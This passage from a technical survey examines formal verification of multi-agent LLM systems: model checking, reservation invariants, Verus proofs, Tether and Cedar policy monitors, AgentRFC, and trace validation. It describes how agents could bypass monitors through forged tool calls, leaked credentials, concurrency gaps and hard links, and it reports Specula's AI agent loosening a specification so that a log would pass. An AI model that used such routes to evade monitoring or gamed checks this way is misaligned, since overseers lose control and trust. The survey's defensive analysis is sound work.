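The first property holds by construction because each write invalidates all other copies. To show that it can fail, Parakhin tests a faulty upgrade action that lets two agents gain exclusive access, and reports that TLC finds two modified copies. But in the printed specification, the first agent's write would invalidate the second agent's copy, so the second agent could no longer write. TLC must have checked a different version.

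The third property fails in the printed specification. It requires an agent's number of reads, minus the document version at its last synchronisation, to be at most 3. An agent starts with no reads and version 1 and can read repeatedly, so after five reads the difference is 5 − 1 = 4. The property also doesn't measure how old a copy is, because it subtracts a version number from a count of reads. Since reads and versions can grow without limit, the reported 2,400 states must come from a further bound that the printed text omits, and that bound may have hidden the violation.

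Parakhin expects the properties to hold for ten agents because the specification treats all agents alike, but adds that he has "not verified it and will not claim it". The problems with the printed specification appear with far fewer than ten agents.

### TraceFix

In these three projects, people wrote the specifications. In work presented in May 2026, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, have a language model write one and use TLC's counterexamples to correct it. The specification describes a coordination protocol, meaning who may send which messages to whom, and when each agent takes and releases shared resources. The process has five stages:

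1. From a description of the task, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the tests) lists the agents, locks, counters and message channels, with the kinds of message each channel may carry. Software checks that the list is consistent.
2. The model writes each agent's part in PlusCal, a language that resembles ordinary pseudocode and translates automatically into TLA+. Where an agent has to make a decision, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, the model writes both options, and TLC explores both.
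3. TLC searches for violations, with at most three messages waiting in each channel by default. It reports a channel that exceeds its bound as a violation instead of ignoring the extra message.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the trace and edits the PlusCal code. Stages 3 and 4 repeat until TLC finds nothing.
5. Each agent receives its part of the protocol in its prompt. At run time, a monitor rejects any message, lock or channel that isn't on the list from stage 1.

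The benchmark has 48 tasks in 16 scenarios, including software builds, medical consultations and laboratories with shared instruments. Thirty of the 48 protocols passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Of the protocols for the 16 hardest tasks, only four passed on the first attempt. TLC's final searches took less than a minute each. On average, writing and repairing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost about $4.33.

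The traces show why checking schedules by hand is hard. In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor produce a survey paper. The analyst handles one request from each researcher and finishes. If the reviewer then asks a researcher to revise, the researcher sends the analyst a new request and waits for an answer that never comes. The reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer. TLC's trace of this deadlock had 97 steps. After two repairs, TLC explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

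Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repairs. All nine tasks that used only locks passed on the first attempt, because the language model used the standard remedy of taking locks in a fixed order. The difficulties came from messages, especially when agents could retry or choose between branches.

Five repairs dealt with searches that took too long, either by allowing fewer waiting messages or by simplifying the retries in the model. These repairs make the 100% success rate less impressive because, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, simplifying can remove behaviour that the task was supposed to include. For tasks simplified this way, the result applies to a simpler protocol than the one first drafted. In a separate test, one of the hard tasks counted among the 48 successes failed to finish within five minutes even at the default bound.

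TLC checked four main properties: two agents never hold the same lock, the agents never reach a state in which none can continue, no lock remains held at the end, and no message remains unread. None of these is a policy about which actions are permitted. Suppose A takes the lock on the account, pays $60 and releases the lock, and B then does the same. All four properties hold, but the company has spent $120, which exceeds the $100 limit. To catch this, someone would have to add the total spent to the specification and state the limit as an invariant.

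### How the repaired protocols performed

Xia and colleagues then ran agents on all 48 tasks in simulation, with and without injected tool failures. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs for each arrangement. Livelock means agents keep acting without making progress.

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompts, monitor rejects undeclared operations | 81.5% | 8.8% |
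| Protocol in the prompts, no such monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator handles all locks and messages for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat room without locks or channels | 29.3% | 32.6% |

In the table, the mediator had about half as many deadlocks as the monitored arrangement, but it could not adapt when a tool failed, so it often left the last objectives unfinished. The deadlock result contradicts Xia and colleagues' claim on the project's web page that the monitored arrangement matches or beats the others on every measure.

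The gap between the first two rows comes from the monitor, not from model checking, because the second arrangement also used the verified protocol. A better test of TLC's contribution kept the monitor and compared protocols that had passed TLC's checks with versions that hadn't, in 270 runs on 15 tasks. With the protocols that had passed, deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% to 14.1% of runs, and the average share of objectives completed rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The benefit was largest when tools failed and agents had to retry.

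Protocols that cannot deadlock in the model still deadlocked in practice because the monitor checks whether an operation is on the list but not whether the agent performs it at the right point. An agent that may use two locks can therefore take them in the wrong order. The account specification lets an agent ask for anything, so its result holds however the language model behaves. The TraceFix specification assumes that each agent follows its part of the protocol exactly, so its guarantee depends on a real language model following its prompt. Xia and colleagues propose extending the monitor to track each agent's place in the protocol. That would remove the dependence, but it might limit the freedom that let agents recover from failed tools.

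## Proofs that hold for any number of agents

TLC's results apply only to models of the size it has searched, however large. A proof can cover models of any size because it doesn't require checking each state. It shows that a statement is true at the start and that no step by any agent can make it false, so the statement remains true after any number of steps. Logicians call such a statement an inductive invariant.

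### The reservation proof

Reservations, which set money aside before a payment goes out, have a short proof of this kind. Let *L* be the limit, *S* the total spent and *R* the total reserved. Agent *a* holds a reservation of *r*_a, which is zero if it has none, and *R* is the sum of these amounts. The monitor carries out each of three operations as one uninterrupted step:

| Operation by agent *a* | Condition | *S* afterwards | *R* afterwards | Effect on *S* + *R* |
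|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve *x* | *r*_a = 0, *x* > 0 and *S* + *R* + *x* ≤ *L* | *S* | *R* + *x* | Rises, but to at most *L* |
| Commit | *r*_a = *x* > 0 | *S* + *x* | *R* − *x* | None |
| Cancel | *r*_a = *x* > 0 | *S* | *R* − *x* | Falls by *x* |

At the start, *S* and *R* are both zero, so *S* + *R* ≤ *L*. The table shows that none of the operations can make this false, so it is true in every state the system can reach. Since *R* is never negative, *S* ≤ *L* is also true, and the company never spends more than $100.

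This argument holds for any number of agents because it doesn't depend on how many there are. Even if TLC could search every state of a system with ten agents, that result wouldn't cover systems with eleven.

The claim that *R* is never negative needs its own justification. Suppose the bank confirms A's $60 payment twice, and the software commits it twice. Then *S* is $120 and *R* is −$60, so *S* + *R* ≤ *L* still holds, but the recorded spending is $20 over the limit. The rules in the table prevent this because the first commit sets *r*_a to zero, and a commit requires an amount above zero. A request to reserve −$60 would also cause harm, because it would let another agent reserve $160. The full invariant therefore states that *S* + *R* ≤ *L*, that *R* is the sum of all the *r*_a, and that no *r*_a is negative.

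If the company adds an operation later, only that operation needs a new argument. A refund lowers *S*, so it is safe. Lowering the limit is safe if the new limit is at least *S* + *R*. A nightly billing job that adds its charges directly to *S* is not safe. It would have to reserve the money first.

### A true statement that is not inductive

The company only cares about *S* ≤ *L*, but this can't be proved directly by induction because it is not inductive. Suppose *L* is 100, *S* is 60 and *R* is 60. This state satisfies *S* ≤ *L*, but one commit raises *S* to 120.

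*S* ≤ *L* is still true in every state the system can reach. A state with $60 spent and $60 reserved never occurs, because the monitor would have refused the reservation. But *S* ≤ *L* doesn't include reservations, so a proof that assumes only *S* ≤ *L* can't rule out that state. TLC avoids this problem because it visits only reachable states. A person writing a proof has to find the missing facts and add them to the invariant, which is often the hardest part of the proof.

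A proof can also fail because the system has a real fault. In the monitor with separate check and payment steps, suppose the total is $60 and B already has approval for another $60. This state also satisfies *S* ≤ *L*, and B's payment then pushes *S* above *L*. But here the system can reach the state, through schedule 2, so no additional facts can make the proof succeed.

### What agents may assume about each other

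The reservation proof considers the whole system at once. Programmers usually write and check one component at a time, and need to know what the others might do while it runs. In 1976, Susan Owicki and David Gries published a method for checking concurrent programs this way. The programmer first writes down what should be true between consecutive steps of one program, and proves the program correct as if it ran alone. They then show that no step of any other program can make those statements false.

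The method finds the fault in the monitor with separate steps. Between A's check and its payment, the statement "*S* is at most $40" should be true, since A is about to add $60. A's program is correct when it runs alone. But if *S* is $0 and B then pays $60, the statement becomes false, so the proof fails at the step that causes the overspending.

When the agents use reservations, the statement between A's two steps is "A holds $60, and the full invariant is true". B's operations change only B's reservation and preserve the invariant, so none of them can make the statement false.

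The Owicki-Gries method checks every assertion in each program's proof against every step in all the other programs. Ten different programs with three assertions and three steps each need 10 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 810 checks, and the programmer has to see all ten programs. If all agents go through the same monitor code, checking two arbitrary agents against each other is enough.

Cliff Jones's rely-guarantee method, from the early 1980s, removes the need to see the other programs. Each component has a rely condition, which describes the changes it can tolerate from others, and a guarantee, which describes the changes it may make itself. For the operations on the shared account, with primes marking values after a step, these are:

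- Rely of agent *a*: *r*_a′ = *r*_a, and if the invariant was true before the step, it is true afterwards.
- Guarantee of agent *a*: *r*_b′ = *r*_b for every other agent *b*, and if the invariant was true before the step, it is true afterwards.

Each agent's guarantee implies every other agent's rely condition. The programmer therefore has to check the three operations against the guarantee only once, and adding an eleventh agent requires no new work on the other ten.

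When the check and the payment are separate steps, no such pair of conditions exists. A and B each rely on no other agent raising *S* between their own check and payment. But each raises *S* when it pays, so neither can guarantee what the other needs.

The method also exposes less obvious dependencies, such as a timer that cancels old reservations. The timer changes *r*_a from outside A, which violates A's rely condition. The company can either stop the timer from cancelling a reservation once its payment has been sent, or add the timer to the proof as another participant.

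The monitor can provide these guarantees for AI agents by offering only the three operations. CoAgent's serializability argument instead relies on a language model repairing its own work correctly.

### Khan's machine-checked proofs

A person can check the reservation proof in a few minutes. Real software stores its state in maps, logs and text, and a proof about it has far too many small steps to check reliably by hand. Khan therefore used Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust. The programmer states what must be true before and after each function runs, and Verus uses an automatic solver to prove it. Khan reports 274 proof obligations, which are the separate claims Verus had to prove, and all of them succeeded. (A count that includes more supporting results gives 295.)

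The obligations concern very different things:

| Subject | Obligations | What the proofs are about |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors for the four faults | 24 | Executable Rust functions |
| No stale generation under three runtimes | 40 | Abstract state machines |
| Refinement of those state machines | 84 | Detailed models of the Rust runtimes |
| Locks and concurrent steps | 13 | A model of lock events, and an interface to a real lock |
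| No cascades | 52 | A model (25) and an executable prototype (27) |
| No reordered effects | 18 | Models (11) and an executable prototype (7) |
| No phantom tools | 14 | A model (5) and an executable prototype (9) |
| No conflicting reads from a replicated store | 9 | A model |
| How LangGraph and AutoGen handle shared values | 15 | Models of the two mechanisms |
| All the protections combined | 5 | Models |

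A detector reads a log of operations and reports whether a fault occurred. Khan proves that each detector reports every history that satisfies the formal definition of the fault (completeness) and no others (soundness). An ordinary log doesn't record which operations depend on which, so the definition for cascades is a substitute that covers any history in which an agent read a value no surviving write had produced. If the company enters the $100 limit during setup without logging it, the detector falsely reports a cascade as soon as an agent reads the limit. Logging the initial values as writes prevents this.

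**Runtimes.** Khan proves that three versions of the software that runs agents' operations never allow stale generation. In the locking version, the central invariant is that each cell has at most one holder, so nothing else can change the total between A's read and A's commit. The stricter snapshot version checks at every commit that nothing the operation read has changed since. The default snapshot version skips this check for operations that write nothing, and Khan's theorem about it assumes that every operation writes something. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the read-only operations that caused stale generation in 3% of support-ticket sessions.

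**Refinement.** These safety proofs are about simplified state machines. To connect them to the software, Khan defines a function α that turns each detailed state into a simplified one, and proves for every possible step that

if the detailed system can go from *c* to *c*′, the simplified one can go from α(*c*) to α(*c*′).

For example, the snapshot runtime stores a history for each cell, such as "$0 at time 0, $60 at time 1", while the simplified machine stores only the latest value and its time. The function α discards the older entries. When a commit adds "$90 at time 2" to the history, the simplified machine replaces $60 with $90. If every step matches in this way and the two start in matching states, every run of the snapshot runtime matches a run of the simplified machine, and none of those runs contains stale generation. This argument requires the times in each history to increase,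 which Khan proves as another inductive invariant.

The detailed system in these proofs is a description that mirrors the Rust program's data, not the program itself. If Khan copied something incorrectly into the description, Verus would not detect it. The link between proof and program is stronger for the snapshot runtime's most important decision, whether to commit or abort, because the runtime calls the function that Verus verified. Unverified code still prepares that function's input.

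These runtimes are part of a reference library written for the project, although Khan describes them as "deployed". The proofs don't cover any commercial agent framework. Even the 15 obligations about LangGraph and AutoGen concern Khan's models of how those frameworks update shared values.

### Models and prototypes

For each of the protections against cascades, reordered effects and phantom tools, Khan proved properties of a model and then wrote a verified prototype. The three runtimes do not include these protections.

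The cascade protection gives each operation a list of everything it depends on, directly or through other operations. When an operation aborts, the software also aborts every operation whose list includes it. Khan proves that no surviving operation depends on an aborted one. The theorem covers only the records, since aborting an operation doesn't recover money that has already left.

Khan tested this protection on the 120 sessions in which a supervisor retracted a plan, and it prevented a cascade in all of them. These results agree with what the proof predicts, but the tests used a separately written program for the same protocol, not the verified one.

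For reordered effects, a sequencer holds back each effect until all earlier ones are ready. If effect *i* is ready at time *c*_i, the sequencer releases effect *k* at

*e*_k = max(*c*_0, …, *c*_k).

Adding another time to the set can't lower its maximum, so *e*_k ≤ *e*_(k+1), and the effects happen in the right order however long each one takes. This works for changes the software can prepare and hold, such as database writes. It doesn't work with a payment service that moves the money as soon as it receives the request, so those calls have to run one at a time. Khan ran calls one at a time with LangGraph's ToolNode, and none of the 33 turns with several calls had effects out of order.

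The protection against phantom tools comes in two versions. The first aborts the operation if the chosen tool has disappeared or its declared interface has changed by the time the operation commits. The second gives the agent a fixed set of tools at the start, so later changes don't affect it. Khan proves that both prevent the fault, but they handle revocation differently. If the company withdraws a card-payment tool because of fraud, the first version stops the payment, while the second still lets the agent use the tool.

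### What the proofs take for granted

Verus lets programmers insert an `assume` statement, which it accepts without proof. Khan's proofs contain none, but Khan points out that this doesn't mean they rest on nothing. The declared trusted base has four parts:

- Verus itself and its automatic solver.
- Verus's standard library, including its assumptions about hash maps.
- Two axioms about how the models represent data. One states that different text identifiers always become different numbers. The other states that the text "NULL", which the runtime uses for a missing value, corresponds to zero in the simplified machine.
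- Three unproved statements about a mutex, which is a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. They cover taking the lock, releasing it and the order in which threads observe events.

The two axioms are modest, and the behaviour of the mutex matters more, because the refinement proofs treat each start and each commit of an operation as a single step. In the real program, each takes many small steps, and only the mutex keeps other threads out while they run. Khan proves that if the mutex works as described, every concurrent run reduces to the one-step-at-a-time form that the other proofs need.

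However, Khan describes a mutex from the parking_lot library when discussing refinement, but relies on the one in Rust's standard library when discussing concurrency. If a thread crashes while holding the standard mutex, Rust marks the lock as "poisoned", which warns other threads that the data may be half-updated. The parking_lot mutex releases the lock as usual, without this warning. Khan's argument that a crash can't expose half-finished data relies on poisoning and on a separate proof that the modelled code doesn't crash while holding the lock.

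Khan lists poisoning, weak memory and liveness as remaining gaps. Weak memory means that a processor may let one thread see another's writes out of order. Khan examined this with GenMC, a model checker designed for such effects. It found no lost updates with two, three or four threads, but this is a bounded result like TLC's, not a proof for every number of threads.

None of the theorems proves liveness, so none guarantees that an agent's operation eventually completes. The locking software that silently dropped 40.7% of operations in Khan's scripted tests is consistent with all the theorems.

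The declared list also omits the hand-written description of the Rust program and the unverified code that prepares the inputs. Khan discusses both elsewhere, and they belong in the trusted base for anyone relying on the proofs.

### When the model's output is random

Khan assumes that a language model always produces the same output from the same input. Real models usually don't, but the machine-checked proofs don't use this assumption. They allow an operation to write any value, just as the account specification in TLA+ allowed an agent to request any amount, so they also cover a model that answers at random.

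The assumption affects what can be concluded from a detected fault. Suppose A reads a total of $0 when the current total is $60, and then buys a $30 item. If A always gave the same output for the same input, running it again with the current total would show whether the stale value changed its decision. With random outputs, A might choose differently on a second run even if it read $0 again, so one comparison isn't enough to tell.

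A log without stale generation also shows only that the fault did not occur in that run. Estimating how likely the fault is when agents receive the same instructions again requires repeated runs, and Khan leaves the statistical guarantee as an open problem.

### Proving a policy right

None of Khan's 274 obligations includes a spending limit. If the company stores each payment as its own record, A and B can each add a $60 payment without changing anything the other has read. No generation is then stale, so a runtime that Khan has proved correct can commit both payments. Storing the total in one cell fixes this case, but the runtime would still let an agent write $500 in that cell. The company also has to state its policy and enforce it at each commit.

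The opposite problem occurs when the monitor perfectly enforces a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a company might forbid agents to upload its inventory file but forget that an agent can copy the inventory into a report and upload the report.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for coding agents and a way to prove that a policy has no such holes. The monitor runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records its system calls (its requests to the operating system). It then infers simpler actions from these calls, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one". If the policy permits the actions, the monitor applies the command's changes to the real system, and otherwise discards them.

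Every file has a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and a copy receives the label of the original. When the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report becomes Sensitive, so one rule against uploading sensitive files covers any number of intermediate copies. The agent's context also has a label, which rises when the agent reads something more sensitive.

The company writes its policy in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. To show that an unwanted state is unreachable, Sistla and colleagues ask a language model to write a proof by induction on the sequence of actions. Lean checks every step, so the proof doesn't depend on trusting the language model. If the state is reachable, the language model can instead look for a sequence of actions that leads to it.

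Sistla and colleagues prove seven properties of a policy with 24 rules, for any starting labels and action sequences of any length. One is that an agent starting without secret data never receives any. The proof uses induction, like the reservation proof. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise the label of the agent's context, and the policy allows neither if the data is Secret. Combining two labels that are at most Sensitive gives another that is at most Sensitive. All other actions leave the context label unchanged, so it never reaches Secret.

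### Whether the sequences include concurrent steps

In Tether's proofs, the monitor decides on one action and updates the labels before it considers the next. The theorems cover every possible sequence of actions, including any formed by merging the actions of two agents. They don't show that two agents running at the same time produce a sequence in the right order.

Suppose a company used this monitor for agents A and B without changing it, and the report currently contains the sensitive inventory:

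1. A's upload command reads the report, and the monitor's network proxy holds the request.
2. B replaces the report with a public template. The monitor allows this and changes the report's label to Public.
3. The monitor checks A's upload against the current label, Public, and releases the request with the inventory in it.

The monitor's sequence is "B copies, A uploads", which the policy correctly allows. But A read the file before B replaced it, so the sequence doesn't describe what happened, and the inventory has left the company even though the theorem is still true.

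To cover two agents, the company could let only one command run at a time, from its first read until the monitor has applied or discarded its changes. Alternatively, it could save each file's label when a command reads the file, use the saved label for the check, and reject the command if another agent has since changed anything the command read. Someone would then have to prove that every concurrent run matches one of the sequences in the theorems.

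The model also has only one context label. If two agents share it, a file A reads can stop B from uploading anything. Giving each agent its own label avoids this, but the policy proofs then need new cases for messages between agents. Sistla and colleagues leave both multi-agent workflows and policies that count actions to future work. The policy language can compare labels but can't add up payments, so it can't yet express the $100 limit.

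Even a single agent can create concurrency by starting a program in the background. Tether stops recording system calls when the main command ends, so a policy has to block background programs to be safe. In tests, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of harmless runs, but the tests included only actions the monitor can model, so they provide no evidence about background activity.

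The trusted base includes the operating system, the recording of system calls and the software that infers actions from them. Attacks by a language model on an early version succeeded 40% of the time, partly because the inference software overlooked hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. The proofs about the policy did not cover those faults, because they start from actions that the software has already identified.

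### Proofs about Cedar

Amazon's policy language Cedar has proofs about its evaluation engine that hold for any policy. *Cedar* (2024) defines mathematically how the engine evaluates a policy and reaches a decision, and reports Lean proofs of several properties of the design.

The engine that companies use is a separate program in Rust. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the developers first write a simple model of each component in Lean and prove that it has the required properties. They then run the Rust program and the model on the same inputs and compare the results. The developers found and fixed four bugs while modelling Cedar's validator, which checks policies for errors before anyone uses them, and proving it sound.

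Cedar's proofs don't cover concurrent steps because they don't cover sequences of steps. The engine receives one request with the relevant data and returns one decision. If A and B each ask to spend $60 and the application passes Cedar a total of $0 both times, both approvals are correct for the data Cedar received. Sistla and colleagues point out that Cedar's policy analysis tools also consider only single actions.

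Such proofs still support an assumption of Fernandez's theorem, that the monitor's decision is correct for the state it receives. A company could call Cedar inside the reserve operation, with a policy that permits a reservation only if *S* + *R* + *x* ≤ *L*. The proofs about Cedar would then support the claim that it approves a reservation only when the condition is true for the numbers supplied. A serializable database transaction would have to ensure those numbers are current when the software records the reservation. With both in place, the reservation proof applies to any number of agents.

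## Whether the running system matches the verified model

The reservation proof is about three operations on a few numbers. It covers a company's real payments only if every payment goes through those operations, the database runs each operation as a single step, and the recorded total matches the money that has left the account. If any of these is false, the proof is still correct, but the company can spend more than $100.

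### Where the model and the system part ways

A monitor has complete mediation if every action must pass through it before taking effect. A bypass is any route that avoids the monitor. For example, agent A could bypass it by using a payment password left in a file that the agent can read. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and the web-software company Vercel fixed flaws in July 2026 that let tools run without a genuine request from the agent's language model. Official notices for these flaws include AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) and two records in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) and *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*.

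A forged request that bypasses the language model still reaches the monitor if the monitor sits directly in front of the payment tool. The reservation proof already allows for such requests because it assumes that agents may ask for anything. A rule in the agent's prompt, however, has no effect on a request that the model never made. The safest arrangement is for the monitor alone to hold the bank password, so that no other program can pay.

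The database can also give weaker guarantees than the proof assumes. PostgreSQL uses read-committed isolation by default. At that level, if the reserve operation reads the reserved amount, adds $60 in the program and writes the result back, one agent's reservation can overwrite the other's (a lost update), and both payments go out.

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is a platform for services that keep copies of one ledger on several machines. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that the lead machine answers a client before the other machines have copied the transaction. If the lead machine then fails, the transaction can become invalid. A monitor that reserved $60 on such a ledger and paid immediately could lose the record of the reservation, and B could then reserve the same money. The monitor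 therefore has to wait until CCF reports the reservation as committed before it pays.

If the bank's reply gets lost and the software retries A's payment, the bank may pay twice while the ledger records one payment of $60. The proof can't show this if its model can't represent repeated messages. CCF's original specification had this limitation because it described the network as a set of messages, so resending one that was already in transit changed nothing. Howard and colleagues had to use a multiset, which counts copies, when they compared the specification with the real program.

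Finally, a tool may do more than its description in the model. For example, the monitor may reserve $60 for a purchase and the supplier then add $8 for delivery, or an agent with a command line may start a rented server that charges by the hour. In both cases, the ledger still shows a total within the limit. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement each night would reveal the difference, but only after the money has been spent. A prepaid $100 card would stop the excess payment, provided that the supplier can't charge more than the card holds.

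### AgentRFC's 11 invariants

Agents increasingly reach tools and each other through shared protocols, so a gap in a protocol can affect every system built on it. The preprint *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) models five of these protocols in TLA+: MCP, which connects agents to tools; A2A, which lets agents give each other tasks; ANP, which is for negotiation between several parties; ACP-Cap, a developing standard for communication between agents; and ACP-Client, which connects coding agents to editors.

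They check the protocols against 11 invariants:

| Invariant | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Identity verifiability | No action succeeds for an agent without a verified identity |
| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties each list of tools or abilities to the agent that declares it |
| Delegation monotonicity | An agent passes on only capabilities that it originally had |
| Prompt integrity | Outside text can't change the agent's controlling instructions |
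| Consent explicitness | The user agrees before a sensitive operation |
| Audit completeness | Every operation leaves a record |
| Fail-secure defaults | An error leads to the most restrictive behaviour |
| Credential integrity | Closing a session revokes its credentials |
| Wire format integrity | Every message has a defined structure |
| Session lifecycle | The protocol covers every state of a session, including suspension and recovery |
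| Composition safety | Security properties survive when protocols are joined |

The method has four steps:

1. Zheng and Zhang extract every clause of the protocol's documents that affects behaviour, and note whether it says MUST, SHOULD or MAY. For MCP, they found 37 clauses in eight documents.
2. They turn the clauses into structured records of who acts, under what conditions and with what result. Each action belongs to the protocol, to the environment (such as a credential expiring) or to an attacker.
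3. They compile the records into TLA+ and run TLC separately for each invariant. If they combined the invariants, TLC would stop at the first violation and hide the rest.
4. An adapter translates the steps of a counterexample into real calls to the protocol's software, and a test checks whether the invariant fails there too.

TLC found 33 violations across the five protocols. There are 55 combinations of protocol and invariant, but Zheng and Zhang write that ACP-Cap failed four of the seven principles they checked, so they may not have tested all 55.

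The fourth step covers much less. Zheng and Zhang ran 42 live tests on software for only two protocols, and they describe adapters for MCP and A2A. Some of the MCP tests inspect source code instead of replaying a trace. They say the tests confirmed violations in real software, but they don't publish the number because they are still disclosing the details to the developers. Elsewhere in the preprint, they describe this testing as ongoing.

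The 33 violations in the models also vary in seriousness. Some break a requirement marked MUST in the protocol's documents. Others are possible in the model because the documents never mention the property. Of the nine examples that Zheng and Zhang classify, only two involve a MUST. One is MCP's requirement that servers sanitise tool output. Zheng and Zhang say the reference development kit doesn't do this, but the requirement applies to servers, and a server built with the kit could still sanitise its own output.

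Some of the printed formulas are weaker than the requirements in the table. The audit completeness formula requires only that there be at least as many audit records as messages. If the software records A's payment twice and B's not at all, the invariant still holds because the counts match.

Delegation monotonicity requires only that an agent pass on capabilities it originally had, so an agent can pass its whole budget to each of two others. Zhu and Wang's ledger prevents this duplication when an agent forks. None of the 11 invariants limits a total, so a protocol could satisfy all of them and still allow the overspending in schedule 2.

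Zheng and Zhang also built five models in which a bridge connects two protocols, or two servers or groups that use the same protocol. TLC found violations of 20 of the 21 invariants for these models. In one pattern, an operation that needs the user's consent under one protocol bypasses that requirement by going through another that doesn't require it, even though both parts work as documented. Operations on the bridge can also be missing from both protocols' audit records, so an engineer who checked both would find nothing wrong.

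The models have only two or three agents and two capabilities, so the usual limits of small models apply to the properties that held.

### Checking logs against the specification

Khan's refinement proofs relate every step of a program's description to a simpler model. Trace validation takes less work and starts from the real program, which writes a log as it runs. A model checker then searches for a run of the specification that matches the log.

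Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, define a match as follows. Let *S* be the set of finite runs that the specification allows, and *T* the set of runs that fit the log, with any values allowed for whatever the log leaves out. The log is compatible with the specification if

*S* ∩ *T* ≠ ∅

so at least one run must belong to both sets. Take the merged model of the account, in which an agent checks and pays in one step, and suppose the real program logs two lines:

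1. A paid $60, and the total is $60.
2. B paid $60, and the total is $120.

The first line of the log matches a step of the model. The second doesn't, because the model doesn't allow B at a total of $60. TLC reports the mismatch, and the engineer has to find out whether the program, the logging or the specification is wrong.

Leaving values out of the log makes it easier to collect but can hide a fault. Suppose the log records only that A paid and B paid, and the specification allows payments of any whole-dollar amount up to the limit. The model checker TLC can fill in $1 for each payment, so the log passes even if the agents actually paid $60 each and broke the limit.

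Cirstea and colleagues recommend logging an event once the program has updated shared state, such as by sending a message or releasing a lock. If the program logged "B paid" before A's payment but B's money left afterwards, the log would have the payments in the wrong order.

### What Microsoft found

CCF's protocol for agreeing on the ledger modifies a published protocol called Raft enough that the original proofs no longer apply. Howard and colleagues wrote a specification with 17 actions and 13 variables, and added 15 logging statements to the C++ program. Changing the test software and logging took about a day, and getting most of the logs to match the specification took about two engineer-months, including improvements to TLC.

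Model checking, random simulation of the specification, close reading and trace validation revealed six serious bugs in the protocol, five affecting safety and one affecting liveness. None had caused a known problem for customers.

The team found one bug by combining trace validation, simulation and testing. The leader keeps a number for each of the other machines, its followers, that records how much of the ledger the follower is known to share. In the specification, this number stayed the same when a follower rejected an update, but trace validation showed that the program could lower it. The team changed one line of the specification to match the program, and simulation then found a run of 34 states in which lowering the number broke one of the main safety properties. A test based on this run confirmed that the program could treat entries as committed too early.

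Another bug let a follower delete committed entries. The team's existing tests had been triggering it, but they passed because they checked the wrong things or checked at the wrong moments. Trace validation exposed the bug because it compares every logged step with the specification. In the test the team wrote to reproduce the bug, the trace had reached 305 events by the time the bug appeared.

### What a matching log leaves open

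Like a test, a log covers only the schedules that occurred. A thousand logs of schedule 1 would fit the merged model of the account, even if the program checks and pays in separate steps. In CCF, model checking explored about 100 million states of the specification, while the end-to-end tests reached about 10,000. Cirstea and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee of correctness, even when engineers have thoroughly verified the specification.

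CCF's logs also come from tests, because the production version leaves out the logging code. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) instead describes checking a cluster's stream of audit events in batches. This can cover schedules that nobody thought to test, but it can detect a violation only after it has happened.

A specification can also match too many logs. One that allowed the total to change to any number at any time would match every log of totals. This risk grows when a language model repairs the specification. In an example from *Specula* (2026), a system for automatically modelling existing code, an AI agent made a log fit by letting a machine overwrite the end of its ledger unconditionally. The log passed, but the specification now allowed a delayed message to delete a committed entry. Specula therefore also checks repaired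 specifications against the protocol's safety properties.

*OmniLink* (2026), a trace-validation tool for concurrent programs, assumes that the program, the logging statements or the model could be wrong, and reports a failure if they disagree. But if a payment bypasses the monitor, the monitor's log has no entry for it, and the remaining entries may still fit the model. To detect the bypass, the company needs a second record from somewhere the payment must pass through, such as the bank.

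### Choosing the schedule

Ordinary tests leave the order of steps to chance. In controlled scheduling, a test harness pauses every agent and process before each relevant step and selects which one continues. To produce schedule 2, it lets A check, holds A, lets B check, and releases A's payment and then B's. The fault appears every time, whatever the normal delay between check and payment.

With more agents, there are too many schedules to test them all, and choosing which agent runs next at random before each step can make some faults very unlikely to appear. For example, if a fault appears only when B completes 20 steps before A takes its first, a harness that tosses a coin before each step produces this order about once in a million runs.

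*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes a scheduler that makes far fewer random choices. The paper defines a fault's depth as the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to cause it. The fault with B's 20 steps has depth 1, because it only requires B's last step to come before A's first. The overspending has depth 2, because A must check before B pays and B must check before A pays.

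To look for faults of depth *d* among *n* threads that take at most *k* steps in total, their scheduler works like this:

1. It gives each thread a different random priority.
2. It picks *d* − 1 random points among the *k* steps.
3. It always runs the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something. At each chosen point, it moves the running thread to a priority below all the starting ones.

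Each run finds a given fault of depth *d* with probability at least

1 / (*n* × *k*^(*d* − 1))

Roughly, the factor 1/*n* is the chance that the right thread starts with the lowest priority, and each factor 1/*k* is the chance that a priority change occurs at the right step.

In the account example, two agents take four steps, so the bound is 1/(2 × 4) = 1/8. The actual chance is 1/4. If A starts with the higher priority and the priority change comes after its check, B checks and pays before A can pay, which is schedule 3. The same happens with the roles reversed if B starts with the higher priority. Burckhardt and colleagues give this as one reason their scheduler often does better than the worst-case bound.

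If each run finds the fault with probability *p*, then *N* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 1% gives the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of finding it:

| Threads | Steps | Depth | Minimum chance per run | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
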